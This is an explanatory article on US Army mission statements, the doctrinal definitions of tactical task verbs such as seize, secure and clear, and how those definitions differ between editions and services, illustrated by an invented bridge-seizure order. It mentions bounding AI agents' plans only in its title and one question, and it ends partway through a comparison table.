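# Defined task verbs and commander's intent in military orders, and their use for bounding AI plans

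## What a military order contains

A military order is an instruction from a commander that a subordinate has a duty to carry out. Modern armies write their orders to a fixed layout and take the key verb from a short list, which includes seize, secure, clear and contain. Each verb has a set meaning that all officers in the same army have learned. Beside the verb, the commander writes the reason for the action.

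US Army doctrine, the published guidance on how the force intends to plan and fight, sets out the layout. Since 2022 the order formats have been in the planning manual FM 5-0, the U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), which replaced several chapters and appendices of an older staff manual. Infantry leaders learn the same layout from the U.S. Army's *ATP 3-21.8* (2024), the manual for rifle platoons and squads. The Army revises these manuals often, and Battle Order's archive page *ATP 3-21.8 Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* lists a version from June 2025. U.S. Marine Corps training material on combat orders describes the layout as common to all the US armed forces, the forces of NATO members and others overseas.

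### Why an order has to work without its author

An order is already old by the time soldiers act on it, partly because each headquarters needs time to plan. US officers learn to use no more than a third of the available time for their own planning and leave the rest to their subordinates. Suppose a brigade headquarters learns at 1800 that one of its companies must hold a bridge by 0600 the next morning. The brigade issues its order at 2200. The battalion below it takes a third of the remaining eight hours and issues its own order at about 0040, and the company follows at about 0227. The platoons then have about three and a half hours to prepare, move and fight in the dark. By 0600, the information about the enemy in the brigade's order is at least eight hours old. Headquarters send a warning order, an early notice with just enough information for subordinates to start preparing, which eases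 the time pressure but does not keep the information current.

The other reason is that the finished order rests on a forecast of what the enemy will do, and the enemy has every reason to upset it. The U.S. Army has platoon leaders test a plan by war-gaming it, which means stepping through the operation from start to finish, action by action, against at least one course the enemy might take. They also compare their plan with the enemy course they think most probable.

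When the forecast fails, the subordinate may be unable to ask for new instructions. The enemy may be jamming the radio, a hill may block the signal, or the unit may be keeping silent because a transmission would give away its position. The commander may also be dead. The U.S. Army requires leaders to confirm, in their final checks before an operation, that the second in command of each element can take over in the leader's absence. Even a working radio does not always help, because an officer who finds the bridge on fire may have only minutes to decide, and headquarters needs time to hear the report, consider it and reply.

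A commander cannot write an instruction for every contingency beforehand. If events can go either of two ways at ten points in an operation, a complete set of conditional instructions has to cover 1,024 paths. Nobody has time to write that, and the officer who would have to remember it may not have slept for a day and a half. Armies mostly issue short orders instead. The U.S. Marine Corps prefers a short, simple order that conveys the commander's will to a long and complicated one. The U.S. Army tells platoon leaders to leave out unnecessary information and to issue "mission orders", which it says give subordinates the greatest possible flexibility in how they accomplish their tasks. A good order therefore leaves some decisions to subordinates on purpose. The difficulty is to make sure that they decide roughly as the commander would have.

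### The five paragraphs

A full operation order has five paragraphs, always in the same sequence.

1. **Situation.** The facts as the commander understands them: the enemy, the ground, and what higher headquarters and neighbouring units are doing.
2. **Mission.** One sentence with the unit's main task and the reason for it.
3. **Execution.** How the commander means to carry out the mission. This is usually the longest paragraph. It holds the commander's intent (a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result), the outline of the plan, the tasks for each subordinate unit and the instructions that apply to all of them.
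4. **Sustainment.** Ammunition, fuel, food, transport and the care of casualties. The Marine Corps heads this paragraph "administration and logistics".
5. **Command and signal.** Where the commander will be, who takes over if the commander is lost, and which radio frequencies and code words to use.

The third "paragraph" can run to many pages in the order of a large headquarters. It also contains most of the planning. Once a platoon leader has worked out a course of action, for example, it becomes paragraph three.

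According to the U.S. Marine Corps, standard formats make orders quicker to understand, less likely to omit something and easier to refer to. The U.S. Army also uses the format as a checklist, and a leader who has already covered an item in a warning order can state "no change". A listener who knows where each item belongs notices at once when one is missing. But the format can only ensure that each heading has something under it. An order with five complete paragraphs can still contain a sentence that two officers interpret differently, and the most important sentence to get right is the mission statement in paragraph two.

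### The mission statement

A mission statement answers five questions: who, what, when, where and why. *The Warfighter Handbook* (2025), a draft guide for leaders of small US Army units, combines most of them into one question that a leader should be able to answer: what essential task must the unit complete, where and when, and for what purpose?

Here is an invented example. "Not later than 0600, B Company seizes the bridge at Objective OAK in order to let the brigade's tanks cross."

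| Element | Words in the order | Function |
|---|---|---|
| When | Not later than 0600 | Deadline for the task |
| Who | B Company | The unit responsible |
| What | seizes the bridge | **The task**: a verb and its object |
| Where | at Objective OAK | Location of the task |
| Why | in order to let the brigade's tanks cross | **The purpose** |

An objective here is a place that the commander has marked on the map and given a code name. The time is a deadline, so B Company may take the bridge earlier if it can. "Seizes" is one of the verbs with a set meaning, roughly to take possession of a place by force. The "who", "where" and "when" narrow the task to a particular company, bridge and deadline.

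The words "in order to" link the task to the purpose. The task before them is an action by B Company, while the purpose after them is an action by another unit, because B Company has no tanks to send across. Either can be achieved without the other. If B Company takes the bridge at 0530 but the tanks never arrive, the company has done its task but the purpose has failed. If engineers lay a floating bridge a mile downstream at 0500, the tanks can cross the river without B Company's bridge. An officer who knew only the task would then keep attacking, and might lose soldiers for a crossing that the brigade no longer needed.

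The division into task and purpose also appears outside the US forces. Sri Lanka Navy doctrine defines every mission as tasks and their purpose, but adds that lower tactical units may have only tasks and no mission statement of their own. US infantry practice states purposes at a lower level. In the U.S. Army's *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2007), a predecessor of the current platoon manual, the platoon leader also outlines a purpose for the additional tasks in the platoon's order.

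### Echelons

The company and the brigade in the example are different echelons, or levels of command. In the US Army, a squad has about nine soldiers. Three or four squads make a platoon of around forty, several platoons make a company of one or two hundred, several companies make a battalion, and several battalions make a brigade of a few thousand. The next levels up are the division and the corps. Each unit receives an order from the level above, makes its own plan, and writes an order for the level below.

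The wording changes at each level of command, and the purpose links each order to the one above it. The brigade wants its tanks over the river, so B Company's task is to seize the bridge, and its purpose is to let the tanks cross. The company commander might then tell one platoon to suppress the machine guns on the far bank in order to let another platoon get onto the bridge. The tanks' crossing is two steps removed from the first platoon's task, and that platoon's order may not mention tanks.

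Leaders therefore have good reason to look further up than their immediate superior. The U.S. Army expected a platoon leader to understand the situation and the commander's intent one and two levels higher, at company and battalion. By the same rule, the commander of B Company has to understand what the battalion and the brigade are trying to do, and the purpose in the OAK order comes from the brigade, two levels up. When leaders sketch out a plan, they generally place forces two levels below their own, so a company commander plans in terms of squads even though the order goes to platoons.

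How fully an order specifies the method also depends on the echelon. The U.S. Army wants platoon leaders to allow the greatest possible flexibility, but it also wants their subordinates to share the leader's vision of what must be done and "when and how it must be done". These instructions are in tension, though they are easier to reconcile in a platoon than they would be in a brigade. A platoon leader can gather the squad leaders around a model of the ground and walk them through the plan, and will probably be within a few hundred metres of them during the fight. A brigade commander can do much less of that for a company commander across a river.

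### Specified and implied tasks

When B Company's commander receives the battalion's order, they must first identify everything it requires, including what it does not state.

Specified tasks are those the higher headquarters has written down. The Sri Lanka Navy tells planners to look for them mainly in the execution paragraph, and warns that they may also appear in the mission statement, the coordinating instructions or an annex. "Seize the bridge" is a specified task, and so is an instruction on page nine for B Company to report when the first tank is across.

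Implied tasks are the ones the recipient has to work out. *The Warfighter Handbook* has leaders ask which implied tasks the unit must carry out to accomplish its specified ones. Nobody has told B Company to get to the river without being seen, search the bridge for explosive charges or clear wrecked vehicles off the road, but it is unlikely to succeed if it does none of these things. Planners then pick out the essential task or tasks from both groups, the ones on which the mission depends, and put them in the unit's own mission statement. If there are several tasks, the Sri Lanka Navy wants the priority of each stated clearly.

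Some implied tasks follow from the verb and others only from the purpose. To seize a defended bridge, a company must first reach it, and the commander could infer that from the task alone. But a company on foot has no reason to care whether the bridge can bear the weight of a tank. The commander thinks of sending an engineer to inspect the supports only because the last eight words of the OAK order mention the brigade's tanks. Without those words, the specified task would be the same, but it would no longer imply the inspection.

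Units also have drills and standing procedures for routine matters that are neither specified nor implied tasks, such as posting sentries or reacting to unexpected contact with the enemy. *The Warfighter Handbook* notes that a platoon can start rehearsing these before the operation order arrives. An order can be short partly because its readers share so much training, and a reader without that training would have many more questions than B Company's commander.

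### What the Objective OAK order leaves open

Even a well-trained commander would have questions, however. The sentence about Objective OAK does not settle any of these:

- How much force may B Company use? May it call artillery onto the far bank if a stray shell could bring down the bridge?
- Does seizing the bridge include the buildings at either end, or the high ground from which the enemy could fire on it?
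- How long must the company stay: until the first tank is over, until the last one is over, or until another unit relieves it?
- What if the enemy has gone and the bridge is empty?
- If the defenders pull back, should the company chase them?
- What if the enemy destroys the bridge before the company gets there, or damages it so that soldiers can walk across and tanks cannot drive?
- If a shallow ford turns up nearby, may the company take that instead?
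- At 0600 the fight is still going on. Is the bridge worth the same losses at 0700?

Other parts of a full order would answer some of these questions. The commander can draw a boundary on the map or forbid artillery fire near the bridge, and a separate directive on the use of force will usually apply. For the rest, B Company must rely on the twenty words of its mission statement, mainly one verb and one clause explaining the purpose. Which of the remaining questions does the verb answer, and which does the purpose answer? Could a verb and a purpose also bound the plan of an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions with software tools or machines?

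## How US Army doctrine defines a task verb

The US Army has published a definition of "seizes", which settles some of the open questions about Objective OAK. The definition is in an appendix to *Tactics* (2023), field manual FM 3-90. The appendix covers 27 tactical mission tasks, which the Army describes as the results or effects that commanders want to achieve. Any of them can serve as the "what" of a mission statement.

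The Army used to divide the tasks into actions by friendly forces and effects on enemy forces. In 2023 it dropped the two categories and put the whole list in alphabetical order. Sorting the tasks by what they act on gives a newcomer a better idea of the range:

| Acts mainly on | Tactical mission tasks |
|---|---|
| An enemy force | attack by fire, canalize, contain, counterreconnaissance, destroy, disengage, disrupt, fix, isolate, neutralize, reduce, suppress, turn |
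| A place or route | block, clear, control, interdict, occupy, retain, secure, seize |
| A friendly force | exfiltrate, follow and assume, follow and support, support by fire |
| An obstacle or an enemy force in the way | breach, bypass |

Some of the names don't make their meaning obvious. A unit canalizes an enemy when it restricts the enemy's movement to a narrow zone, and turns an enemy when it forces it from one route onto another. A unit exfiltrates soldiers when it gets them out of enemy-held ground by stealth or deception. Counterreconnaissance, the only noun on the list, covers everything a unit does to stop the enemy from scouting and watching it.

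The 2023 manual still appears to be the current edition as of October 2026. The U.S. Army's *Operational Terms*, a dictionary updated monthly online, also defines terms and lists the manual that governs each definition. The wording may change again because the Army is adapting its doctrine to the lessons of drone warfare, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance'* (2026).

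### What an entry contains

Each entry in the appendix opens with a sentence that states the result the unit must achieve and what it acts on. To neutralize, for example, is to leave an enemy incapable of interfering with an operation. That definition doesn't specify a method, so a unit may use shells, jamming or both. Only some definitions specify a method. A unit that attacks by fire shoots at the enemy from a distance without closing in, and a unit that exfiltrates must do so by clandestine means.

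A few paragraphs of commentary usually follow. For several tasks, the U.S. Army uses them to tell commanders which details they must add:

- **Attack by fire:** the effect on the enemy, such as to neutralize, fix or disrupt it.
- **Support by fire:** the enemy force, when to attack it, the general area to shoot from, the friendly force to support, and whether to fix or suppress the enemy.
- **Interdict:** how long to interfere with the enemy's use of an area or route, and the exact effect wanted.
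- **Neutralize:** which enemy force or equipment, and for how long.
- **Retain:** which ground to keep from the enemy, and for how long.
- **Secure:** how long to protect the unit, facility or place.

The duration can be set by a clock time or an event, such as the last tank crossing a bridge. By these rules, "C Company interdicts Route RED" is an incomplete order, because the company commander cannot tell whether to close the road or just slow the traffic on it, and does not know when to stop.

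Many entries also contrast a task with the one most similar to it, because tasks with similar names can require very different actions. For example, a company ordered to follow and support the leading force destroys enemy units that the leading force has bypassed, while a company ordered to follow and assume avoids fighting those units so that it is ready to take over the leading force's mission at once.

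Most tasks also have a map symbol, though reduce does not. Staff officers draw these symbols on the sketches they make while comparing plans. A symbol can carry details that the written order lacks. The symbol for clear has arrows joined by a bar, which marks how far the unit should advance and how wide an area it must clear. Some parts of symbols have no meaning. The arrow in the seize symbol points at the objective, but in the secure symbol the arrow's direction has no significance and only the outline around the area matters.

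The commentary contains much of what a subordinate needs. The manual's glossary repeats only the opening sentence for interdict, so a reader who relied on it would not learn that the commander must state a duration and an effect. But some of the commentary gives rules that have little to do with the word's meaning. Under exfiltrate, for example, the U.S. Army requires a force to destroy or disable any equipment it has to leave behind, except medical equipment.

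### Seize and secure

To seize is to take "possession of a designated area by using overwhelming force". In its commentary, the U.S. Army adds that the unit expects the enemy to resist and has to attack. Once the unit has the objective, it clears it by killing, capturing or driving out all enemy forces there. The enemy must also no longer be able to place direct fire on the objective.

Direct fire comes from weapons aimed at a target the shooter can see, such as rifles, machine guns and tank guns. Indirect fire comes from mortars and artillery, which can hit a target behind a hill. Indirect fire is "observed" when somebody can see where the shells land and correct the aim.

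The condition about direct fire makes the OAK task larger than it looks. If B Company's soldiers are standing on the bridge at 0530 and a machine gun on the ridge beyond can still hit them, they have not seized the bridge. The company must make sure that nobody can shoot at the bridge from the ridge, but it does not have to take the ridge itself. This partly answers whether "seizes the bridge" includes the high ground. Under the same definition, driving the defenders out of the objective is enough, so B Company need not chase them unless they stop somewhere with a clear shot at the bridge.

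The Army sets no duration for *seize*, so an officer who knows only the verb cannot tell whether to leave at 0601 or how much longer the company must stay.

To secure something is to prevent the enemy "from damaging or destroying a force, facility, or geographical location". The unit must keep the enemy from overrunning or occupying the place, or hitting it with direct fire or observed indirect fire. The unit can be somewhere else if it has other means to keep the enemy out and prevent such fire. In the Army's plainer version, a secured area is safe enough for a force to build up combat power there and send it out.

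A seized objective is therefore not necessarily secure. B Company can take the bridge and silence every machine gun within sight of it, and artillery shells can still land on the roadway. The shells may come from guns 20 kilometres away, which an infantry company cannot reach. The company can try to get rid of whoever is observing for the guns, and the word "observed" in the definition makes that sensible. But the observer may be a drone, which counts as an enemy surveillance asset like any other under the Army's entry on counterreconnaissance.

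A place does not have to be seized before it can be secured. A company can secure a bridge that its own side has held for a month, and there may be no fighting. A commander can judge the seizure of a bridge complete at a particular moment, but B Company can fail to secure the bridge at any point until the stated time is up.

### Clear and contain

To clear is to eliminate "all enemy forces within an assigned area" by destroying them, capturing them or forcing them to withdraw. The U.S. Army calls for thorough reconnaissance in every case to find these forces, and warns that the task takes significant time and other resources. A commander who lacks the time or resources may limit the task to enemy forces above a stated size. The unit then keeps smaller groups under observation while most of its soldiers bypass them.

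It is harder to show that a unit has cleared an area than that it has taken a bridge. To establish that nobody is hiding in a row of thirty houses, soldiers have to search all thirty. Clearing the area doesn't require them to stay afterwards. If an enemy squad returns the next day, the unit still completed its task, and somebody should have given it a further one, such as to retain the area.

Every seizure includes some clearing, since the unit has to rid the objective of enemy forces. The amount of clearing depends on the objective's outline on the map, even when the written order is the same. If the brigade draws OAK as a circle 200 metres across, B Company has to search the bridge and perhaps a few buildings. If the circle is two kilometres across, it covers a hundred times the area, and the company may have to clear a town.

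To contain is to stop, hold or surround an enemy force so that it has to concentrate its activity on a given front and cannot withdraw any part of its forces for use elsewhere. Unlike seize and clear, this task can succeed even if the enemy loses no soldiers or ground. The enemy can still move within the limits the commander has set, which may be a line on the ground or a period of time. The commander may also name the enemy unit.

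The Army points out that an attacker normally needs more combat power to clear enemy forces from an area than to contain them in it. But containing them can still take a large force, as the manual's appendix on encirclement shows. In 1944, after the Allies had liberated the rest of France, German forces still held several fortified ports, and each German division there tied down roughly one Allied division. In the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, one Israeli division isolated the whole Egyptian 3rd Army. The U.S. Army attributes the difference to supplies, saying that a surrounded force that has them, or can get more, takes a force of about its own size to contain.

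### Eight verbs compared

The contrasts are clearer with four more verbs alongside. The quoted words are from the manual.

- **Control:** a unit "maintains physical influence over an assigned area", either by being in it or by dominating it with weapons. It does not have to remove every enemy soldier.
- **Occupy:** a unit moves into an area "to control it without enemy opposition".
- **Block:** a unit denies the enemy "access to an area or an avenue of approach", an avenue of approach being a route that an attacking force can use.
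- **Fix:** a unit prevents the enemy "from moving from a specific location for a specific period".

The table below compares all eight on the same questions. "Not stated" means the answer is not clear from the definition and commentary. A few of the other answers are inferences from the wording.

| Verb | Must the unit be in the place? | Is opposition expected? | May enemy fire still reach the place? | May the enemy move? | Must the order give a duration? |
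|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seize** | Yes | Yes | Direct: no. Indirect: not ruled out | Not inside the objective | No |
| **Secure** | No | Not stated | Direct: no. Indirect: not if observed | Not into the place | Yes |
| **Clear** | Yes, to search it | Yes | Not stated | Only out of the area | No |
| **Contain** | No | Yes | Not stated | Yes, within set limits | Optional |
| **Control** | No | Not stated | Direct: yes. Indirect: yes | No ground movement through the area | No |
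| **Occupy** | Yes | No | Not stated | No ground movement through the area | No |
| **Block** | Sometimes | Yes | Not stated | Yes, except along the blocked approach | Normally |
| **Fix** | No | Yes | Not stated | No | Yes |

Some tasks include others. A unit that occupies an area also controls it, but it can also control an area from a hill outside. Controlling an area requires much less than securing it. The enemy cannot send ground forces through a controlled area but can still fire into it, so a company may control a crossroads that is too dangerous to stand on.

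Block, contain and fix leave the enemy less and less freedom to move. A blocked force can go in any direction except the one the unit has closed. A contained force can move only within set limits, and a fixed force has to stay where it is. A more restrictive task does not always take more fighting. The U.S. Army suggests, for example, that a unit might fix an enemy by transmitting false orders that the enemy believes came from its own commander.

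The Army also says that fix is always a supporting effort. A company commander who reads "fix" in an order therefore knows that another unit has the main job. In the Army's example, one unit fixes the enemy's reserve until another has secured an objective.

### Changing the verb in the Objective OAK order

Suppose the battalion changes B Company's task verb but keeps the purpose, "in order to let the brigade's tanks cross".

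**Secure.** The commander now has to add a duration to the order: "Not later than 0600, B Company secures the bridge at Objective OAK until the last tank has crossed." 0600 was the deadline for an attack, but now it is the time from which the bridge has to be safe. Until the crossing is over, B Company must post soldiers well away from the bridge, search the hills for artillery observers and watch for drones, which may well be too much work for one company. If an enemy observer guides a mortar round onto the bridge at 0900, the company has failed, even though it might have finished its task at 0545 had the order said "seizes".

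If the enemy already holds the bridge, B Company has to drive the enemy off before securing it. The verb "secure" does not specify that attack, so the company's planners would have to identify it as an implied task. Of the eight verbs, "secure" probably comes closest to what the brigade wants. A careful commander might assign B Company two tasks, to seize the bridge and then to secure it.

**Clear.** The natural wording would be "clears Objective OAK", since the task applies to an area. B Company now has to search every cellar and culvert within the outline on the map. To finish by 0600, it must start earlier or get help from another unit. The task is complete when no enemy forces remain in the area, regardless of the bridge's condition. If the defenders blew up the bridge and withdrew, B Company could correctly report at 0600 that it had cleared OAK, even though the tanks could not cross.

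Seize has a milder version of this problem. Its definition mentions possession of an area, and a company can possess two riverbanks with a ruined bridge between them. B Company's order says "seizes the bridge", so its commander could argue either way about whether the task was complete, but the purpose would clearly have failed.

An order to **occupy** the bridge means that nobody expects B Company to have to fight for it. The battalion would give the company little or no artillery support and might use some of its soldiers elsewhere. If scouts find defenders on the bridge at 0430, the company can no longer occupy it in the Army's sense. It may attack, wait or ask for help, but its task no longer matches the situation.

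Less harm is done when a unit expects opposition and finds none. If B Company has orders to seize the bridge and finds it empty, the company has strictly speaking occupied the bridge rather than seized it, because it used no overwhelming force. A sensible commander would not count that as a failure. In any case, the U.S. Army describes the opposition in a seizure as "anticipated", and the company did anticipate opposition.

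**Control.** B Company could stay on the near bank and control the bridge by covering it with machine guns and missiles, as long as no enemy ground force could cross. The enemy might still be able to fire at every tank on the bridge, but the company would have authority over the traffic, because a unit that controls a route also directs friendly movement along it.

**Contain, fix and block.** None of these verbs makes sense with the bridge as its object. "B Company contains the enemy at Objective OAK" is a proper order, but it lets the enemy keep the bridge, which would defeat the task's purpose unless the brigade meant to cross somewhere else. Fix would suit a company in a supporting role, such as keeping an enemy reserve from moving until B Company has the bridge. Another company might block the road from the north to protect the crossing from a counterattack, but the enemy could still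 try the road from the east.

The verb also affects the resources B Company should receive. The Army tells commanders to keep each subordinate's mission consistent with the resources they allocate to it, and notes that a defending unit needs far more resources to destroy an enemy force than to disrupt it. If the battalion changed "contains" to "clears" without adding soldiers, artillery or time, the order would be poor even if its wording were clear.

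### Thresholds and inconsistencies

Some definitions require a judgement on which two competent officers could differ. To destroy an enemy force is to make it combat-ineffective until it is reconstituted, or rebuilt into a unit that can fight. The U.S. Army gives no percentage of losses at which this happens, saying instead that the damage needed depends on the unit's type, discipline and morale. An observer can count burning vehicles from a distance but cannot see morale. A badly led battalion may fall apart after losing a tenth of its soldiers, while a good one may fight on after losing half. For a single weapon, such as a tank, the Army has a stricter test that an engineer could check by inspection, which is whether the tank is so badly damaged that it cannot perform any function or be made usable again without being entirely rebuilt.

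Suppress, neutralize and destroy form a rough scale based on how the enemy recovers. A suppressed machine-gun crew can fire again once the shelling stops, while a destroyed unit needs rebuilding. Neutralize lies between the two, but its boundary with suppress is unclear. Under suppress, the Army says that the target recovers when the effects lift, "unlike the neutralization task". But under neutralize, it says that a target may recover after someone replaces casualties or repairs damage, or when the neutralizing effort stops. In that last case, the two tasks are hard to tell apart, except perhaps by how much the target could do in the meantime.

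The manual is also inconsistent about *secure*. The opening sentence rules out any damage to the place. The commentary then requires the unit to prevent direct fire and observed indirect fire. A few lines later, a comparison with *control* drops the word "observed" and rules out all indirect fire. The difference matters for a bridge, because the enemy can find its position on a map and destroy it with artillery without anybody watching. If that happened, B Company would have failed to secure the bridge under the opening sentence, but its commander could cite the narrower commentary in defence.

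The entry for "clear" has a smaller discrepancy. Its definition covers "all enemy forces", but the commentary gives the aim as leaving the enemy unable to carry out organized resistance and interfere with the unit's mission. One soldier hiding in an attic is an enemy, but he is hardly organized resistance. The Army lets commanders set a minimum size when they want to leave small groups alone, so an order without one presumably includes him.

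### Words with a second meaning

"Fix" has two definitions in the same manual. As a tactical mission task, it means to prevent the enemy from moving from its location. It is also one of four "obstacle effects", which are what a commander wants mines, ditches and wire to do to an attacker in combination with gunfire. In this sense, it means to slow the attacker's movement within an area so that the defenders have time to find and hit it. Engineers whose obstacles slow an enemy column to walking pace have achieved the obstacle effect, but someone using the task definition would conclude that they had failed.

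The other three obstacle effects, block, disrupt and turn, also share their names with tasks, but the two senses of each are close enough that confusing them would matter less. The U.S. Army still warns, under block and disrupt, that obstacles alone cannot accomplish the task. Each of the four terms has one map symbol as a task and another as an obstacle effect.

Clear and reduce have a second sense in the work of opening routes:

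| Verb | As a tactical mission task | In opening a route |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear** | Eliminate all enemy forces in an area | Remove an obstacle completely, usually with engineers who follow the fighting troops, and not under fire |
| **Reduce** | Destroy an enemy force that friendly troops have surrounded or bypassed | Make and mark lanes through, over or around an obstacle |

In most orders, the verb's object shows which sense applies. A unit reduces a minefield in one sense and an encircled battalion in the other. But an order to "clear the bridge in order to let the brigade's tanks cross" is ambiguous, because the bridge may hold both enemy soldiers and wrecked trucks, and either would stop the tanks. An infantry officer would probably think first of the soldiers and an engineer of the trucks. The object doesn't distinguish the two senses of "fix", since both apply to an enemy force.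 The reader has to rely on the symbol, or on whether the word appears in a mission statement or an obstacle plan.

### Verbs that are not on the list

In paragraph B-2 of the manual, the U.S. Army says that commanders can describe what they want in words other than the 27 tasks, and that many words in mission statements have only their ordinary English meaning. For example, the battalion could tell B Company to "hold" the bridge or "search" the far bank. "Hold" sounds much like "retain", but it has no set definition, so B Company may have to ask whether holding the bridge includes protecting it from artillery.

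A verb that is not on the list of 27 tasks may still have a defined military meaning. The Army took defeat off the list in 2023, but the glossary still defines it as rendering a force incapable of achieving its objectives. Guard is not on the list either, but it is defined as a type of security operation in which a unit protects a larger force by fighting to gain time while keeping enemy ground troops from observing that force or firing on it directly. The manual also lists guarding prisoners among the jobs of a follow and support force, where the word can only have its ordinary sense, so an officer cannot rely on the list to tell which sense a colleague means.

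According to paragraph B-2, units must share an understanding of what the operation requires, whichever verb the commander uses. The paragraph adds that a task involving only friendly actions is rarely clear enough for a mission statement, and that a solid purpose makes it clearer. For example, "B Company occupies Hill 204" specifies where the company should go. If the order adds "in order to warn the battalion of tanks coming from the east", the company commander also knows which side of the hill to put the lookouts on.

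## How the same verb differs between editions, services and allies

B Company's commander could look up "secure" and still misunderstand an order if its author learned the verb from a different manual. Suppose B Company belongs to the US Army, and the US Marine headquarters running the river crossing orders it to secure the bridge, which the enemy holds. For Marines, securing a place includes gaining possession of it, by force if necessary, but the Army uses "secure" to mean protecting a place from the enemy and has a different verb for capturing it, so the company commander might not know who is supposed to attack the bridge.

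Similar differences arise within one army, because each new edition of a manual can change the wording.

### Who owns a definition

The US Army gives each term a "proponent", the publication with authority over its definition. Other manuals may repeat the definition but must cite the proponent after it. In *FM 3-90* (2023), the manual with the 27 tactical mission tasks, an asterisk in the glossary marks each term for which the manual is the proponent. A term's proponent can change, as when the 2023 edition replaced other publications as the proponent for "attack" and "pursuit" and reworded both definitions. A reader who objects to a definition can send a standard form to the doctrine directorate at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas.

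The US Department of Defense also has a joint dictionary for all the services. MSTP's *Terminology and Graphics*, an article by the Marine Corps programme that trains headquarters staffs, recommends it as the "first stop" for any definition. The Marines have a supplement for terms the joint dictionary lacks, and at the time of the article they also shared a handbook of terms and symbols with the Army. The handbook marked any definition that only one service used. A service can keep its own meaning for a word as long as it labels the difference. The U.S. Army's dictionary of operational terms, *FM 1-02.1*, still puts "(Army)" before a definition that differs from the joint one, as with "attack position".

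NATO publishes its agreed terms in an online database called NATOTerm, and members can add national supplements, as the UK does with JDP 0-01.1. Before the database, NATO had a printed glossary, AAP-6. It did not define every verb that officers needed, and the Canadian army's staff college had to decide what to do about the gaps. *Mission Verbs*, a discussion on a Canadian military web forum, reproduces the college's ranking of sources:

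1. the NATO glossary
2. NATO's manual of map symbols for land forces
3. Canadian doctrine manuals
4. FM 101-5-1, a US Army manual of terms and graphics

The compilers went down their list of sources until they found a definition. Sometimes they found only a related noun and worked out the verb's meaning from that. The NATO glossary, for instance, defined a "delaying operation" but not "to delay". For a few verbs that neither NATO nor Canada had defined, they used the American wording. They expected to revise the list of verbs as NATO defined more of them.

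Officers also need a copy of the current list. The forum discussion began because the file on one poster's website was corrupt and a search of the army's main page had found nothing.

### What changed in the US Army's list

A table in the U.S. Army's *Tactical Mission Tasks* (2013), an appendix to an earlier tactics manual, lists 26 tasks in two groups. Fifteen are actions by friendly forces, such as seize, secure and clear, and eleven are effects on enemy forces, such as contain and fix. The 2023 table lists 27 tasks in one group. It omits defeat and includes interdict and reduce for the first time.

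However, neither of those two tasks was new. The 2013 appendix defines both in full, and only its table omits them. The Army therefore defined 28 tasks in 2013 and later removed one. Interdict dates back to at least 2001, when the U.S. Army's edition included a map symbol for it.

Merging the groups removed some useful information. The 2013 table showed which tasks, including "seize", involve only friendly actions and therefore need a clear purpose beside them the most. Readers of the 2023 edition have to work out which tasks these are.

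The U.S. Army also changed its account of what the verbs are for. In 2013, it described the effects on the enemy as "the what or why of a mission statement", so "contains the enemy reserve" could be one company's task and "in order to contain the enemy reserve" could be another's purpose. In 2023, it described the tasks only as the "what", though it didn't forbid commanders to use them in a purpose.

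According to the 2023 manual's list of changes, the Army modified the definitions of all 27 tasks. Many of the differences from 2013 are only grammatical. "Seize" and "secure" already had their present meanings in 2013, including the conditions about enemy fire. The opening sentence for "destroy" is identical in the two editions, so the Army may have compared the new wording with a version from between 2013 and 2023.

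Three of the small changes could affect an order, though:

- **Interdict.** In 2013, a commander had to state how long to interdict a route or the exact effect wanted. In 2023, the U.S. Army replaced "or" with "and". "C Company interdicts Route RED until dawn" met the old rule but not the new one.
- **Contain.** In 2013, a unit could contain an enemy by stopping, holding or surrounding it, or by causing it to concentrate on one front and keep its forces there. Suppose a company makes a lot of noise on the near bank, and the enemy keeps a battalion opposite because it expects an attack. That arguably met the second half of the old definition. The 2023 definition covers only stopping, holding or surrounding, and treats the enemy's concentration as the result.
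- **Clear.** The 2013 definition required a unit to remove all enemy forces and eliminate organized resistance. The 2023 definition mentions only the enemy forces, and organized resistance has moved to the commentary. This explains the mismatch between the two in the current entry.

The Army says it revised its definitions to make them easier to read and understand. The list of changes has the same remark, "modifies definition", beside "interdict" and "seize", so an officer has to compare the two editions to find out which change matters.

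### Where "defeat" went

Defeat is the only task the Army removed from the 2013 appendix. Under the 2013 definition, a force was defeated when it had temporarily or permanently lost the physical means or the will to fight. Its commander could not or would not continue with the chosen plan, and the force could no longer interfere much with friendly operations. The Army listed visible signs of defeat, such as mass surrenders, abandoned equipment and retreat.

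"Defeat" also had a general definition, separate from its definition as a task. The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2019), a manual on how the Army fights as a whole, became the authoritative source for the general term. The Strategy Bridge's *Defining Defeat* quotes the Army's general definition as making a force "incapable of achieving its objectives". That definition is still in the glossary.

The Army did not explain in its list of changes why it dropped "defeat" as a task, though on the same page it said it removed "ambush" because that had been on the 2019 list by mistake. The most likely reason for dropping "defeat" is that the Army didn't want two definitions of one word. The old task was also hard to verify, since it could depend on the enemy's will to fight. That can't be the whole reason, though, because "destroy" depends partly on morale and is still on the list.

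A force can be defeated under the general definition but not under the 2013 one. Suppose an enemy battalion has orders to hold a town, and B Company's brigade captures the town while the battalion is out on patrol. The battalion has no prospect of retaking the town, so it can't achieve its objective and is defeated under the general definition. But it still has its soldiers, weapons and will to fight, so it is not defeated under the 2013 definition, and it may attack the brigade's supply trucks that night.

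*Understanding Defeat*, an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, goes further and calls the current definition of defeat "backwards". It argues that a commander fights an enemy only because the enemy might prevent the friendly mission from succeeding, so defeat should mean making a force incapable of preventing that success. On this view, the battalion is not defeated if the brigade's mission depends on those trucks. The proposal would save a commander from fighting an enemy more than necessary, but it makes defeat depend on the friendly plan. If the brigade changed its mission at noon, a battalion defeated that morning might no longer count as defeated, although nothing about it had changed.

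The joint dictionary had no definition of defeat when The Strategy Bridge published its article, so it could not settle the matter. The author found this alarming because the US was then trying to defeat the Islamic State in Syria and had no consistent answer about what that would take.

### Seize, secure and clear in three forces

The table below sets the current US Army definitions beside those in the Marine and Canadian texts, both of which are older.

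| Verb | US Army | US Marine Corps | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seize** | Take possession of an area by overwhelming force | Clear an area and obtain control of it | Same as the Marine Corps |
| **Secure** | Prevent the enemy from damaging or destroying a force, facility or place | Gain possession of a position, "with or without force", and prevent its destruction or loss | Gain possession, with or without force, and place troops so as to prevent its destruction or loss "as far as possible" |
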